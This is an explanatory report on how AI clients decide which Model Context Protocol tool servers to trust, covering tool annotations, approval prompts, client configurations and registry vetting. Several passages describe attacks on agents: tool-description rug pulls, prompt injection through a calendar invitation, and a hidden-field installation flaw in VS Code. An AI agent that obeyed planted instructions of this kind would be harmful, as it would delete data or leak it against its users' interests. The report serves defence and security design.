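# Graduated trust for AI tool servers: setting permissions by origin, registry listing and installation

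## How AI tools are connected and what the protocol says about trust

Graduated trust for AI tools means giving outside programs different permissions based on the evidence about them, instead of giving them all the same permissions. These programs let a language model do things it cannot do by producing text alone, such as reading files, sending mail or changing a database record. The main standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek, in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, calls it the de facto standard for linking AI agents to business tools. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though this does not measure the number of users.

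The protocol's specification requires AI applications to distrust the labels a program attaches to its own tools unless the program is trusted. It leaves the applications to decide which programs to trust, and people who build and secure these systems disagree about how to make that decision.

### The path of a request

A user runs an application, such as a chat assistant, a code editor or an autonomous agent, which exchanges text with a language model and connects to servers. In the protocol, a server is any program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's laptop or in a distant data centre. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the application into a "host", which holds the conversation and enforces consent, and "clients", the connectors inside it, one for each server. The specification's rules on tools mostly use "client" to mean the whole application, as this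 report does from here on.

Suppose a user asks an assistant connected to a file server to clear old files out of a folder. The client has already asked the server for its list of tools. As the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page sets out, the server returns a definition for each tool: a name such as "delete_file", a description in ordinary language, and an input format that fixes which arguments the tool takes. The client gives the model these definitions together with the user's request. The model picks "delete_file" and fills in a file name. At this point, the model has only produced text. The client may show the user an approval prompt before it sends the call to the server. The server deletes the file and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model then reports back to the user or picks another tool, and a long task can repeat this loop many times.

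Every message between the model and the server passes through the client. By design, the client keeps the full conversation and gives the server only the context it needs. This makes the client the natural place to set permissions, but the arrangement limits only the messages. Where a server runs determines what else it can do.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page, the client launches a local server as a program on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages over the program's standard input and output, one message per line. Unless someone has restricted it, the program runs with the user's rights. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns that an attacker who gets code into such a server can execute any command with the client's privileges. A hostile file server can therefore delete files as soon as it starts, without triggering an approval prompt,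 because those prompts apply only to tool calls.

With a remote server, the client sends each message over the web to a single address. The messages mean the same thing as they do with a local server (Model Context Protocol, *Overview* of transports, 2026). Since the July 2026 version, every request carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, with no opening handshake or session (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). A remote server cannot open files on the user's disk. It has what the client sends it and any account access the user has granted, such as to a mailbox. However, the user cannot inspect the server's code, and the operator can replace it without touching the user's machine. Remote servers typically serve many clients, whereas local ones typically serve one (Model Context Protocol documentation), so a change by one operator can reach many users at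 once.

### Connecting, calling and believing

Anyone who uses a server faces three decisions about it, and a yes to one need not carry over to the others.

The decision to connect matters most for a local server, since connecting means running a program. Some clients offer one-click installation, in which a link supplies the command that starts the server. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires such a client to show the full command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user's explicit approval before running it. The requirement is now final, but it applies only to one-click installation of local servers. Even there, Delimarsky notes that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and clients may implement the approval dialog badly.

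The Model Context Protocol specification recommends user approval of tool calls but does not strictly require it. Its overview states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the word formal force only in capitals. The detailed page on tools uses "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Under that page, a human should always be able to deny a call, and the client should show the tool's inputs before sending them. According to *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), the protocol has a small core of unconditional requirements and many optional or conditional clauses, so that it stays compatible with very different agents. A client that deletes files without asking goes against the protocol's advice but does not break an absolute rule on prompts.

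The remaining decision is how far to trust the results a server returns. The specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. A check against the declared output format can confirm that a field contains a number or text, but not that the text is true or safe for a model to read. A user might reasonably connect a mail server from a well-known company and let it search without asking for approval, yet still treat every message as text written by strangers.

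### The four behavioural annotations

The protocol lets a server attach optional labels, called annotations, to its tools to help with the decision about prompts. The March 2025 revision introduced them. Four describe how a tool behaves, and a fifth, "title", is a display name. The table uses the definitions in the Model Context Protocol documentation for its official Python library.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | Value that lowers caution |
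|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | True |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, where a false value means it only adds | True | False |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as web search does and a memory tool does not | True | False |

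The destructive and idempotent labels are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. In a March 2026 post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers note that the first three labels mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. The open-world label also matters after the call, because it indicates that the output may contain text from outside sources.

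A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A label that marks a tool as destructive is therefore safe to believe from any server, because the client already treats the tool that way. Only labels that make a tool look safer change the client's behaviour, so those are the ones a dishonest publisher would want to fake. The maintainers give the example of a server that marks a tool read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. They also report that many servers ship without labels and that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults, so the defaults protect less than they might.

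### A rule without a definition

The specification addresses false labels in one sentence, this time with "MUST" in capitals: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The sentence was in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision that introduced annotations, and it is unchanged in the current text on the Model Context Protocol site.

The sentence distinguishes trusted from untrusted servers without giving a test for telling them apart, and neither the page on tools nor the specification's overview defines a trusted server. A server's self-reported name does not help, because the specification warns that two servers may report the same name and that clients should not rely on it to distinguish them. The overview says that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves consent and access control to the people who build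 applications. The US National Security Agency's guidance on the protocol's security design, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), reaches the compatible conclusion that secure defaults have to come from careful implementation, validation tools and clearer specifications.

The gap dates back to the review of the original proposal, which the maintainers recount in their post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with untrusted ones. In the same review, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display name. The reviewers agreed on a compromise in which the specification would call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust hints by default, but let each client decide how much weight to give them based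 on the information it had about the server.

Hosmer's view survives in part. The documentation of the official C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states the stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers come close to this rule when they write that a read-only label from an untrusted server is not actionable, since skipping a prompt only makes sense if the client believes the label. The compromise mostly preserved low-stakes uses. A misleading display name does limited damage, and a system can use a hint as one of several inputs if it checks the hint against other evidence.

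So Spahr-Summers's question has an answer only for a client that already has some reason to trust the server, and the protocol does not provide that reason. The maintainers contrast a company that runs its own servers behind its own login with a person who installs an unknown server from the internet. Many servers fall between these two cases, and the specification leaves each client to decide how to treat them.

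### Three ways harm arises

Whether evidence about a server's origin helps depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

The server may be malicious from the start. Its publisher can hide harmful code in a local program, or attach false labels to a remote tool and misuse whatever data the client sends. The official security guidance also describes malicious start-up commands, which can do damage when the server is installed, even if no tool ever runs. Knowing who published a server is directly relevant to this risk, at least where the publisher has a reputation to lose.

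An honest server may also turn harmful after the user approves it, so evidence gathered at approval may no longer apply. People in the field call this change a rug pull. The protocol lets servers change their tools because software gets updated, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that servers notify clients that have asked for such notices. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes how an attack can use this. The user approves a tool based on a harmless description, the server later supplies a different one, and the client loads the new description into the model's context without asking the user again. The operator of a remote server can make the switch at any time. A local server usually changes when a new version reaches the machine, though its publisher could also build in a delayed change.

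In the remaining case, the server is honest and stays honest but passes on hostile text, which enables prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the results of tool calls all as text, and it cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions that somebody else has planted in that text. For example, an outsider can send the user a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction. A calendar server working as its publisher intended delivers the invitation with the user's other appointments, and the model may follow the instruction as if the user had written it. The maintainers report that researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a separate tool that ran code on the user's machine.

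Malicious servers can use prompt injection too, by planting instructions in a tool's description or output. But when the server is honest, the attacker is a third party, so checking the publisher won't reveal the problem. The danger also depends on what else is connected. A model has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A user can give a model all three by connecting separate servers, none of which looks alarming on its own.

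### The competing answers

The simplest approach is to trust any server the user has installed, because the user chose it. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients went no further than this. Others would leave the choice to a registry, which is a catalogue of servers, or to an administrator who decides which servers an organisation's staff may use. Supporters of signing want cryptographic evidence of who published a server and what source code it came from. Graduated trust combines several such signals and sets a server's permissions accordingly, and some of its supporters have proposed further annotations to inform that judgement. Supporters of containment would put technical limits on the files, network and data that any server can reach, whoever published it, so that less depends on judging the server correctly.

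## The view that installing a server is enough

The specification leaves open which servers to trust, and the simplest view is that a user decides this by installing a server. The client may then rely on the labels of any installed server, even if nobody else has vouched for it, and skip the approval prompt for tools that the server marks as read-only.

### The case for trusting what the user installed

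The person who installs a server usually knows better than any outsider what it is for. A developer who connects a database server knows whether the database holds customer records or test data, and how much damage a wrong change would do. Registry operators can check who published the server, but not whether this developer should connect it to this database.

Ordinary software works the same way. Someone who installs a text editor decides once to trust it, and the editor then opens and saves files with that person's permissions. A malicious local server can delete the user's files as soon as it starts, before the model calls any tool, so its publisher does not need a false label to do harm. A client that runs the server but does not rely on its read-only label is guarding against a smaller risk than the one it has already accepted.

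That argument is hard to rebut for local servers, but it is weaker for remote ones, which depend on what the client sends them. A remote server's operator benefits from a false read-only label because the client stops asking for approval before calls whose arguments may contain the user's data.

Approval prompts also take up users' attention. In *Request*, a post on the user forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user describes connecting an agent to internal databases through a server that, by their account, could only read data. Their organisation had switched off automatic running for safety, so somebody still had to approve every call. Another post, *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, describes clicking "Run" dozens of times in one chat, where the only alternative was to exempt the tool from approval in all future chats. Two complaints don't establish how common the problem is,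 but they show how a client that offers only per-call approval or permanent exemption pushes people towards the exemption. Frequent prompts for harmless calls may also train users to approve without reading, even when a prompt is important.

Finally, under this view, no central authority has to decide which servers are trustworthy. Many people write servers for their own use or for a small team. A rule based on public reputation or a registry listing would rank those servers last, even though their users may know the code better than anyone.

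The risks above come from the server, but a prompt before a tool call also checks the model's choice. Even a trustworthy file server will delete the wrong folder if the model misreads the request or follows an instruction that a stranger planted in a document. Installing the server doesn't mean the user wants that deletion. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls user confirmation of sensitive tools the "primary defense" against both kinds of model error in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Similarly, according to VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents*, a tool that the user has enabled still has to pass the permission checks before it runs. So even if installing a server is enough reason to believe its labels, there is still a good reason to ask before a destructive call.

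### What six clients do

The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients treat installation as the trust signal and "don't distinguish further". The table compares that statement with six clients: VS Code, Cursor, ChatGPT, and the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google).

The vendors' own documentation covers Claude Code, VS Code and Gemini CLI fairly thoroughly. For Codex, the evidence comes from OpenAI's documentation and two articles by the technical writer Daniel Vaughan. For Cursor, it comes mainly from forum posts and outside accounts, and for ChatGPT, only from Dumbris (2026), *MCP Tool Annotations*. "Not established" means these sources do not settle the point.

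| Client | What the user must approve when adding a server | What later prompts depend on | Use of annotations | New approval after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Servers in a project's shared configuration file; plugin servers start automatically | Permission mode | Read-only tools can run in parallel | Changed tool lists load automatically |
| VS Code | The server at its first start, or the whole workspace if the server is configured there | Permission level, saved approvals, sandboxing | Read-only tools ran without a prompt in early 2026; the current approvals guide does not mention annotations | Yes for a changed configuration, according to an earlier guide |
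| Gemini CLI | The project folder, if the user has turned this check on | The user's trust setting for the server, saved approvals | Not among the documented confirmation steps | One decision per folder; changed tools not established |
| Codex | Not established | Approval mode, set per server or per tool | Destructive tools always prompt; read-only tools can run without a prompt | Not established |
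| Cursor | One-click installations, with a warning if the configuration comes from outside | The user's list of exempt tools and servers | Not established | Not established |
| ChatGPT | Not established | Not established | "READ" or "WRITE" badge in developer mode | Not established |

No rule in the table depends on who published the server, which supports the maintainers' statement on the point that matters most for graduated trust. After the user installs a server, most of these clients can still prompt before individual calls. They apply much the same rules to every installed server unless the user changes the settings.

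Gemini CLI separates installing a server from trusting it. Each server has a "trust" setting that is off by default, and turning it on removes every confirmation for that server's tools. The documentation recommends this only for servers that the user completely controls. When the setting is off, the user can approve one call, always allow the tool, always allow the server, or cancel. A user who picks "always allow this server" during a harmless search also lets any tool on that server that deletes things run without confirmation. Cursor's exemptions can likewise cover a single tool or a whole server, according to a reply in the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes finer controls, under which users and administrators write rules that allow particular calls, deny them or require confirmation.

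Codex makes the most use of annotations. According to OpenAI's documentation, a tool labelled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labelled read-only. This rule requires no trust in the server. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) describes a newer "writes" mode that does require trust, because tools labelled read-only run without a prompt and only those labelled as making changes still need approval.

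A user can turn on this mode for every server at once, which means trusting the read-only label of anything installed. A user can also turn it on for one well-known server and keep the others under stricter rules, and OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* shows that approval modes can differ between tools on the same server. This is graduated trust, but the user has to decide what to trust. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* also describes a Codex setting that blocks outright any tool from a given app if the tool is labelled destructive. A dishonest publisher could get around the block by labelling a destructive tool as non-destructive.

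VS Code seems to have moved away from labels. In March 2026, Dumbris reported that it asked the user to confirm every tool not marked read-only. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes three levels for sessions with Copilot, GitHub's assistant. Under "Manual", the user reviews actions that no rule or earlier approval covers. Under "Assisted", a model decides which actions the user should review. "Allow all" skips ordinary confirmations, including those for destructive actions. Claude Code's VS Code extension has taken a similar step. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start in "Auto" mode by default. In that mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions instead of asking the user.

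These changes partly support the view that installing a server is enough. The vendors evidently agree that people should not have to approve every call, but they have replaced many of those approvals with another check on each action rather than concluding that an installed server needs no checking.

GitHub's own server has a read-only mode, which Dumbris describes as a suffix on the server's address that leaves only the tools labelled read-only. About 17% of users turn it on. The other 83% may trust the server, need to write to their repositories, or not know about the mode. Still, the figure suggests that when a restriction is optional, most users of a server will keep its full set of tools.

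### Who did the installing

The argument from the user's knowledge depends on the user having chosen the server. Someone who reads about a server and types the command to add it has chosen it, but servers also reach clients in other ways, and the clients' documentation treats some of these differently.

A server can arrive with somebody else's code, because programmers often store a project's server configuration with the project so that everyone on the team gets the same tools. Someone who downloads the project just to fix a bug gets the configuration too. In interactive sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it uses servers from such a file. It also ignores any approvals for those servers that are included in the project until the user has trusted the folder. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present to answer the prompt, Claude Code loads the project's servers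 without asking, unless the user has already blocked them through other settings.

Gemini CLI handles the unattended case more strictly, but only for people who have turned on its folder check. The check is off by default, according to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*. With it on, an unattended run in an untrusted folder stops with an error unless the user has explicitly bypassed the check. When the check appears, it lists the project's commands and settings and the servers it would connect to, and it flags dangerous choices such as automatic approval of tools. The user can also trust the parent folder, which extends the decision to every folder inside it, presumably including projects the user has not downloaded yet.

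In VS Code, a single decision covers a project's code and its servers. *Workspace Trust* describes a restricted mode that stops unfamiliar code from running automatically, and agents do not run at all in an untrusted workspace. Once the user trusts the workspace, the servers configured in it inherit that trust, according to the *MCP configuration reference*. Only servers from other sources get a separate trust decision. Treating code and servers alike is consistent in one way, because hostile project code could do as much harm as a hostile server. But someone who trusts a workspace in order to edit its code may not have considered the servers it would start.

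Users can also get servers indirectly through plugins, which are packages that add features to a client and can include servers. In Claude Code, enabling a plugin starts its servers automatically. VS Code can also pick up server configurations from other applications on the same machine. By default, it does this for GitHub's command-line agent but not for Claude Desktop, Cursor or other sources.

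One-click catalogues let users install a server without judging its safety themselves. Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions* presents its curated directory as a way to install with "no searching GitHub or vetting code". A user who relies on that promise leaves the judgement to whoever curates the directory, so the decision to install is a decision to trust the registry.

Anthropic's Claude Code makes one distinction that comes close to graduated trust. Some remote servers need login details that a helper command generates when the client connects. If the command comes from a downloaded project or a plugin, Claude Code runs it without the credentials stored in the user's environment, such as keys for paid services, because it is "a command you didn't write". A helper that the user configured can still access those credentials.

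Here the client grades permissions by origin, meaning how the configuration reached the machine, regardless of who published the server. A helper that comes with a downloaded project gets less access than one the user configured, even if the first is for a famous company's server and the second is for an unknown publisher's.

Gemini CLI removes variables that look like credentials from the environment of every server it launches, and passes on only those the user has listed for that server. Its documentation describes listing a variable as informed consent to share that particular data. Consent is narrower here than in the view that installation is enough, because adding a server does not by itself give it access to the user's keys.

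### What an installation dialog can miss

A user's approval is evidence only about what the user could see. Early versions of VS Code showed almost nothing. den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* recounts that clicking an install button on a web page added the server at once, and if the server was local, VS Code immediately ran the command that started it. Microsoft then added a dialog that shows the command first.

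VS Code and Cursor both had such dialogs by July 2025, when Delimarsky proposed making them compulsory for one-click installation of local servers. The proposal, SEP-1024, does not affect servers that are already installed. It also recommends further security measures, such as sandboxing and signatures.

In May 2026, Oasis Security's *Envade* reported that an installation link could set ten fields in VS Code, but the dialog displayed only five of them. VS Code saved all ten. The hidden fields included environment variables, which are settings that a program reads as it starts. Through these, an attacker could make a genuine server package run the attacker's code before its own. The victim would see the familiar package name, the expected command and nothing suspicious.

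The same gap allowed a different attack on remote servers. The link could carry a hidden login header that connected the developer to the server under the attacker's account. The assistant would appear to work normally, but the attacker could read its requests and any documents it sent.

Oasis Security has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells products for controlling AI agents' access, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw by giving it a vulnerability number and shipping a fix. Since version 1.119.1, the dialog has shown environment variables, environment files and headers. Oasis Security built working demonstrations but describes no victims. It also notes that Cursor's dialog already showed environment variables and warned when a configuration came from an external source.

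The flaw matters for the installation view because a user could read every word in the dialog and still approve something they had never seen. SEP-1024 might not have prevented this. Its requirement covers the exact command with "all arguments and parameters" but does not mention environment variables. It also applies only to local servers, whereas the attack with the hidden login worked on remote ones.

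An earlier VS Code guide describes another way to bypass the trust decision. The editor asks the user to trust a server when it first starts and again after its configuration changes, but the guide warns that starting the server directly from the configuration file skips the question. That is reasonable if the user wrote the file, but less so if a colleague or a web page supplied it.

Even a complete dialog shows only how a server starts. VS Code's own example launches a browser-control server with a short command that fetches a named package and runs its latest version. A user who reads that command learns the package's name but nothing about its code. The command would look the same if an attacker had taken over the package the day before, and because it specifies "latest", the user also agrees to run versions that haven't been written yet. Pinning would at least hold the package to one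 version, but the user still wouldn't see what its code does.

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's engineering post *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. These prompts cover commands and file changes as well as calls to servers, so the figure is not specific to the Model Context Protocol.

Most requests from a coding agent are presumably fine, so a careful user would approve them. The 93% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people click without thinking. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a user who caught every harmful request and a user who caught none would differ in their approval rates by only a tenth of a percentage point.

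An approval is evidence that a request is safe only if the user approves safe requests more often than harmful ones. If a user approves 93% of each, an approval carries no information. If the same user approved 93% of safe requests and 10% of harmful ones, an approval would multiply the odds that a request is safe by 9.3. Nobody can calculate this ratio from the overall approval rate. Researchers need an experiment in which they know which requests are harmful, or at least observe whether people look at the requests.

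The best-known evidence of that kind comes from phones. In 2012, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

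The study is old, the laboratory group was small, and people who install tool servers are more likely to be programmers than phone users in 2012 were. Programmers may understand a command line better, but that does not mean they read one more often, especially in the middle of another task. Felt and colleagues also found that a minority noticed the permissions and understood them reasonably well, so the screen was useful to some people. Android changed the design in version 6.0, released in 2015, to ask for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, which let users connect the request with what they were doing.

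Websites provide evidence on labels that show a publisher's identity. Browsers used to display a company's legal name beside the web address if an outside body had checked that the company existed and issued the site an extended-validation certificate. In theory, users could notice when the name was missing and suspect a fake site. Thompson, Shelton, Stark and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this in a large field experiment in Google's Chrome browser by hiding the name from some users on sites with the certificate. Most measures of behaviour did not change. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a panel that users have to open.

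The label could also mislead the few people who read it. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. A large payments company has the same name, so the label would have deceived most customers even though it was accurate.

A client that showed a publisher's verified name in its installation dialog might get a similar result. This is a reason not to rely on users to notice evidence of origin. It is a much weaker argument against software that checks the evidence itself, because software applies the same check every time. An experienced engineer writing on den.dev is similarly pessimistic about signatures, pointing out that Windows has supported signed programs since the 1990s and that "users click through the warnings anyway". This is an opinion, not a measurement.

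### Whether better dialogs would help

Some experiments are more encouraging. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor, Downs and colleagues, 2013), participants did a task that appeared to require installing a browser plugin. They saw what looked like an ordinary installation dialog, but it contained clues that the software might be harmful. Some versions briefly blocked the install button and drew attention to the important information, and people who saw those versions were significantly less likely to ignore the clues. In another experiment, participants first got used to a repetitive dialog, and then the researchers put critical information in it. The versions that made people stop led to two to three times as many informed decisions as the plain one.

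Real warnings can also work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. For warnings about faulty security certificates, they continued about 70% of the time in Chrome but only about a third of the time in Firefox. The browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people always click through.

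It seems fairly safe to conclude from this that an agent client's installation dialog should show everything that affects what the server does, which VS Code's did not until 2026, and should make the unusual parts stand out. A long command followed by a list of environment variables may satisfy a disclosure rule, but the user could still miss the one setting that matters.

The browser results also depend on when the prompt appears. Malware warnings are rare, and they appear because the browser has found a specific reason for concern. Agent clients often ask about routine calls with no sign that anything is wrong. Making each of those prompts slower and more striking would take more of the attention that supporters of the installation view want to save, and much of the benefit would probably fade as users got used to the prompts.

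A client could instead save its most demanding dialogs for servers and actions that seem risky. To identify them, it needs evidence beyond installation, because every server it runs has been installed. The complaint about too many prompts therefore supports the installation view only if the client has no better way to tell installed servers apart. If the user wrote the server, their own knowledge of it will usually be better than any outside evidence. But if it arrived through a link, a plugin or a downloaded project, the user may have approved it based on little more than a package name.

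## The view that registries and administrators should choose the servers

Users often approve servers they know little about, so someone better informed could choose for them. Under this view, a client trusts a server because a registry operator or an organisation's administrator has accepted it. One competent reviewer who spends a day on a server's code can spare thousands of users a job that most of them could not do. If the server turns out to be harmful, the reviewer can withdraw it for everyone. Someone is also accountable for the choice, unlike when a user finds a server through a forum link.

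Dartmouth, an American university, applies this idea to connectors, Anthropic's name for the servers that people add to its Claude assistant. The university's reviewers check a connector for security risk and compliance with its policies. After they approve it, other users can install it without another review unless its scope changes.

The argument assumes that the reviewer examines the server and that the client enforces the reviewer's decision. Registries and clients differ widely on both.

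### How the official registry works

The MCP project runs the official MCP Registry, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which also runs its own server catalogue. The official registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, according to Kraishan's census, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026).

For example, a developer who has written a local weather server may want to list it in the official registry. That registry stores no code, so the developer first publishes the program in a package registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software. The developer then writes a record called server.json. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this record gives the server's unique name, where to find it, how to start it and what it does. For a local server, the location is a package name, and the starting instructions can include command-line arguments and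 environment variables. For a remote server, the location is a web address.

Before publishing the record, the developer has to pass namespace verification. A developer who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice/", such as "io.github.alice/weather-server" (Model Context Protocol documentation). One who proves control of the domain example.com can publish under "com.example". Anyone else would need to gain control of the account or domain to use these names.

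The record for a published version cannot change. To update the server's details, the developer publishes another record with a new version number, and currently cannot delete old records (Model Context Protocol documentation).

The official registry's maintainers intend clients to use other catalogues rather than read the registry directly. They expect these catalogues to copy new records about once an hour, add ratings or select the servers they want, and pass the result to clients. The maintainers leave security scanning to these catalogues and to the package registries that hold the code.

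The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry advise anyone using its data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Anyone can report a server, and the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work. They do not remove a server for having bugs or security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its record "deleted" but normally leave it readable, and each downstream catalogue decides whether to drop the server too. The publisher can appeal.

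The registry still appears to be in preview. In late July 2026, its documentation still warned of breaking changes and possible data loss before general release. The Model Context Protocol working group's April 2026 charter listed the general release of the registry's API as an idea with no target date.

### What a listing proves

A listing in the official registry proves that its publisher controlled the GitHub account or domain in the server's name at the time of publication. This is useful evidence against impersonation when the domain belongs to a well-known company. But since anyone can open a GitHub account, a listing under a stranger's account shows only that the stranger has one.

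For remote servers, the registry checks that the publisher controls the name but, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, "does not verify that you control the remote URL". A verified name can therefore point to an address that someone else runs, and the address can change. Kraishan found that 4.2% of servers with more than one version in the registry had moved their address to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these moves were presumably routine changes of hosting provider, but a client that checked only the name could not distinguish them from hostile ones.

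A listing also doesn't prove anything about the quality of a server's code. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 listed servers for eight classes of threat. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.14% of them, or roughly 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. The most common finding, in 9.57% of servers, was that anyone on the network could reach the server without logging in. These findings suggest carelessness more than malice, and the moderation policy allows such servers to stay listed.

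### Ownership and vetting in six registries

In a larger study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) looked at what happens when registries accept servers with few checks. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025, before the official registry opened. Two of these, npm and Smithery, hold the servers' files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly list links, more than 99% of which lead to public GitHub repositories.

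These links can outlast the accounts they point to. A deleted GitHub account's name becomes available again after 90 days. Whoever registers it can put different code at the old address, and the catalogue will present that code as the original server. Li and Gao found 212 listings exposed to this kind of takeover and another 304 whose owners had changed account names. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but the forwarding ends if somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository.

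Together, these make up about 1% of the entries in the four catalogues, though some servers may appear more than once because the catalogues overlap. Li and Gao tested whether the account names were free and do not report any attacker having taken one. Still, 1% is a high share of unowned listings for a catalogue whose users may run the code with full access to their files.

Some publishers also exposed their own credentials. Li and Gao searched 5,659 example configurations that publishers had posted on mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens, five of them still valid. Such a token could let an outsider change the code of an honest publisher's server. Li and Gao reported this to mcp.so's operators and got no reply, but when they searched again they found only one token, which had expired.

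npm does not require publishers to follow a naming rule. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages there whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many are probably independent attempts to connect the same product, but a user who guesses the official name could easily install a stranger's version.

To measure how well the four link catalogues vetted their servers, Li and Gao built a scanner and ran it on the roughly 31,000 servers whose tools it could extract. It flagged 833 as exploitable, and 37 of the 41 they checked by hand were in fact exploitable. It found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, most of them deliberate demonstrations. The scanner searched for telltale words and labels, so it would miss a subtler attack, but the result suggests that carelessly written servers were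 far more common in these catalogues than openly malicious ones.

Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store vets its servers better than the other registries because the scanner flagged only 1.2% of them. That seems doubtful, because MCP Store also had the highest share of listings with no content, at 4.25%, and 155 of the 304 listings exposed by a change of account name.

Namespace verification would solve part of the ownership problem. While Alice keeps her GitHub account, nobody else can publish an update under her name. But if she deletes it and a stranger registers the same name, the stranger could presumably pass the check, as could someone who registers an expired domain. Li and Gao identify the lack of continuous ownership checks as a basic weakness, and checking only at publication does not fix it.

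### Catalogues that review servers

Some companies select or test the servers in their catalogues. The table compares the official registry with four of these catalogues, using documentation from Docker (2025), GitHub, Anthropic (*Remote MCP server review requirements*) and OpenAI (*Upload and submit your plugin*). OpenAI's directory lists "plugins", which can include a server.

| Catalogue | Evidence of who the publisher is | Check before listing | Check on updates |
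|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No review of the code | Publisher must control the name |
| Docker | Label for known publishers or community servers | AI agents review the code and people make the final decision | Same review for each proposed update |
| GitHub | A GitHub repository behind each entry | GitHub selects the entries | Not established |
| Anthropic | No technical proof of domain ownership | Automatic scan, with tests of every tool for some servers | Ongoing reviews, but developers can change tools at any time |
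| OpenAI | Verified person or business, and control of the server's domain | Automatic scan and a review team | Daily scan, with changed tool definitions held until they pass |

Docker comes closest to the ideal of an expert who reads the code. It pins each local server it builds to one exact revision of the source, so a review continues to refer to the same code. Every night, an automated process looks for newer revisions and proposes an update. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, then examine the changes and grade the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, while a high or medium one produces a warning.

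Docker runs the agents in isolation, with no direct internet access and no credentials to steal, because the code they review might contain instructions meant to mislead them. In December 2025, Docker's staff still read the agents' reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system.

Docker reported that the reviews had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. Attackers may have submitted nothing, or the agents may have missed what they submitted. Docker does not report how many known malicious changes the agents catch in tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a determined attacker.

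GitHub's catalogue opened with servers from partner companies and the open-source community. It sorted them by community activity and by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Popularity helps a developer find the server most people use, but it is not a review of the code. GitHub planned to add servers from the official registry to its catalogue automatically, but its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list their server in the registry and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion, which suggests that a person still decides.

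Anthropic and OpenAI mostly review remote servers. Because the code runs on the publisher's machines, they cannot pin it to a revision and have to judge a server by what it declares and how it responds.

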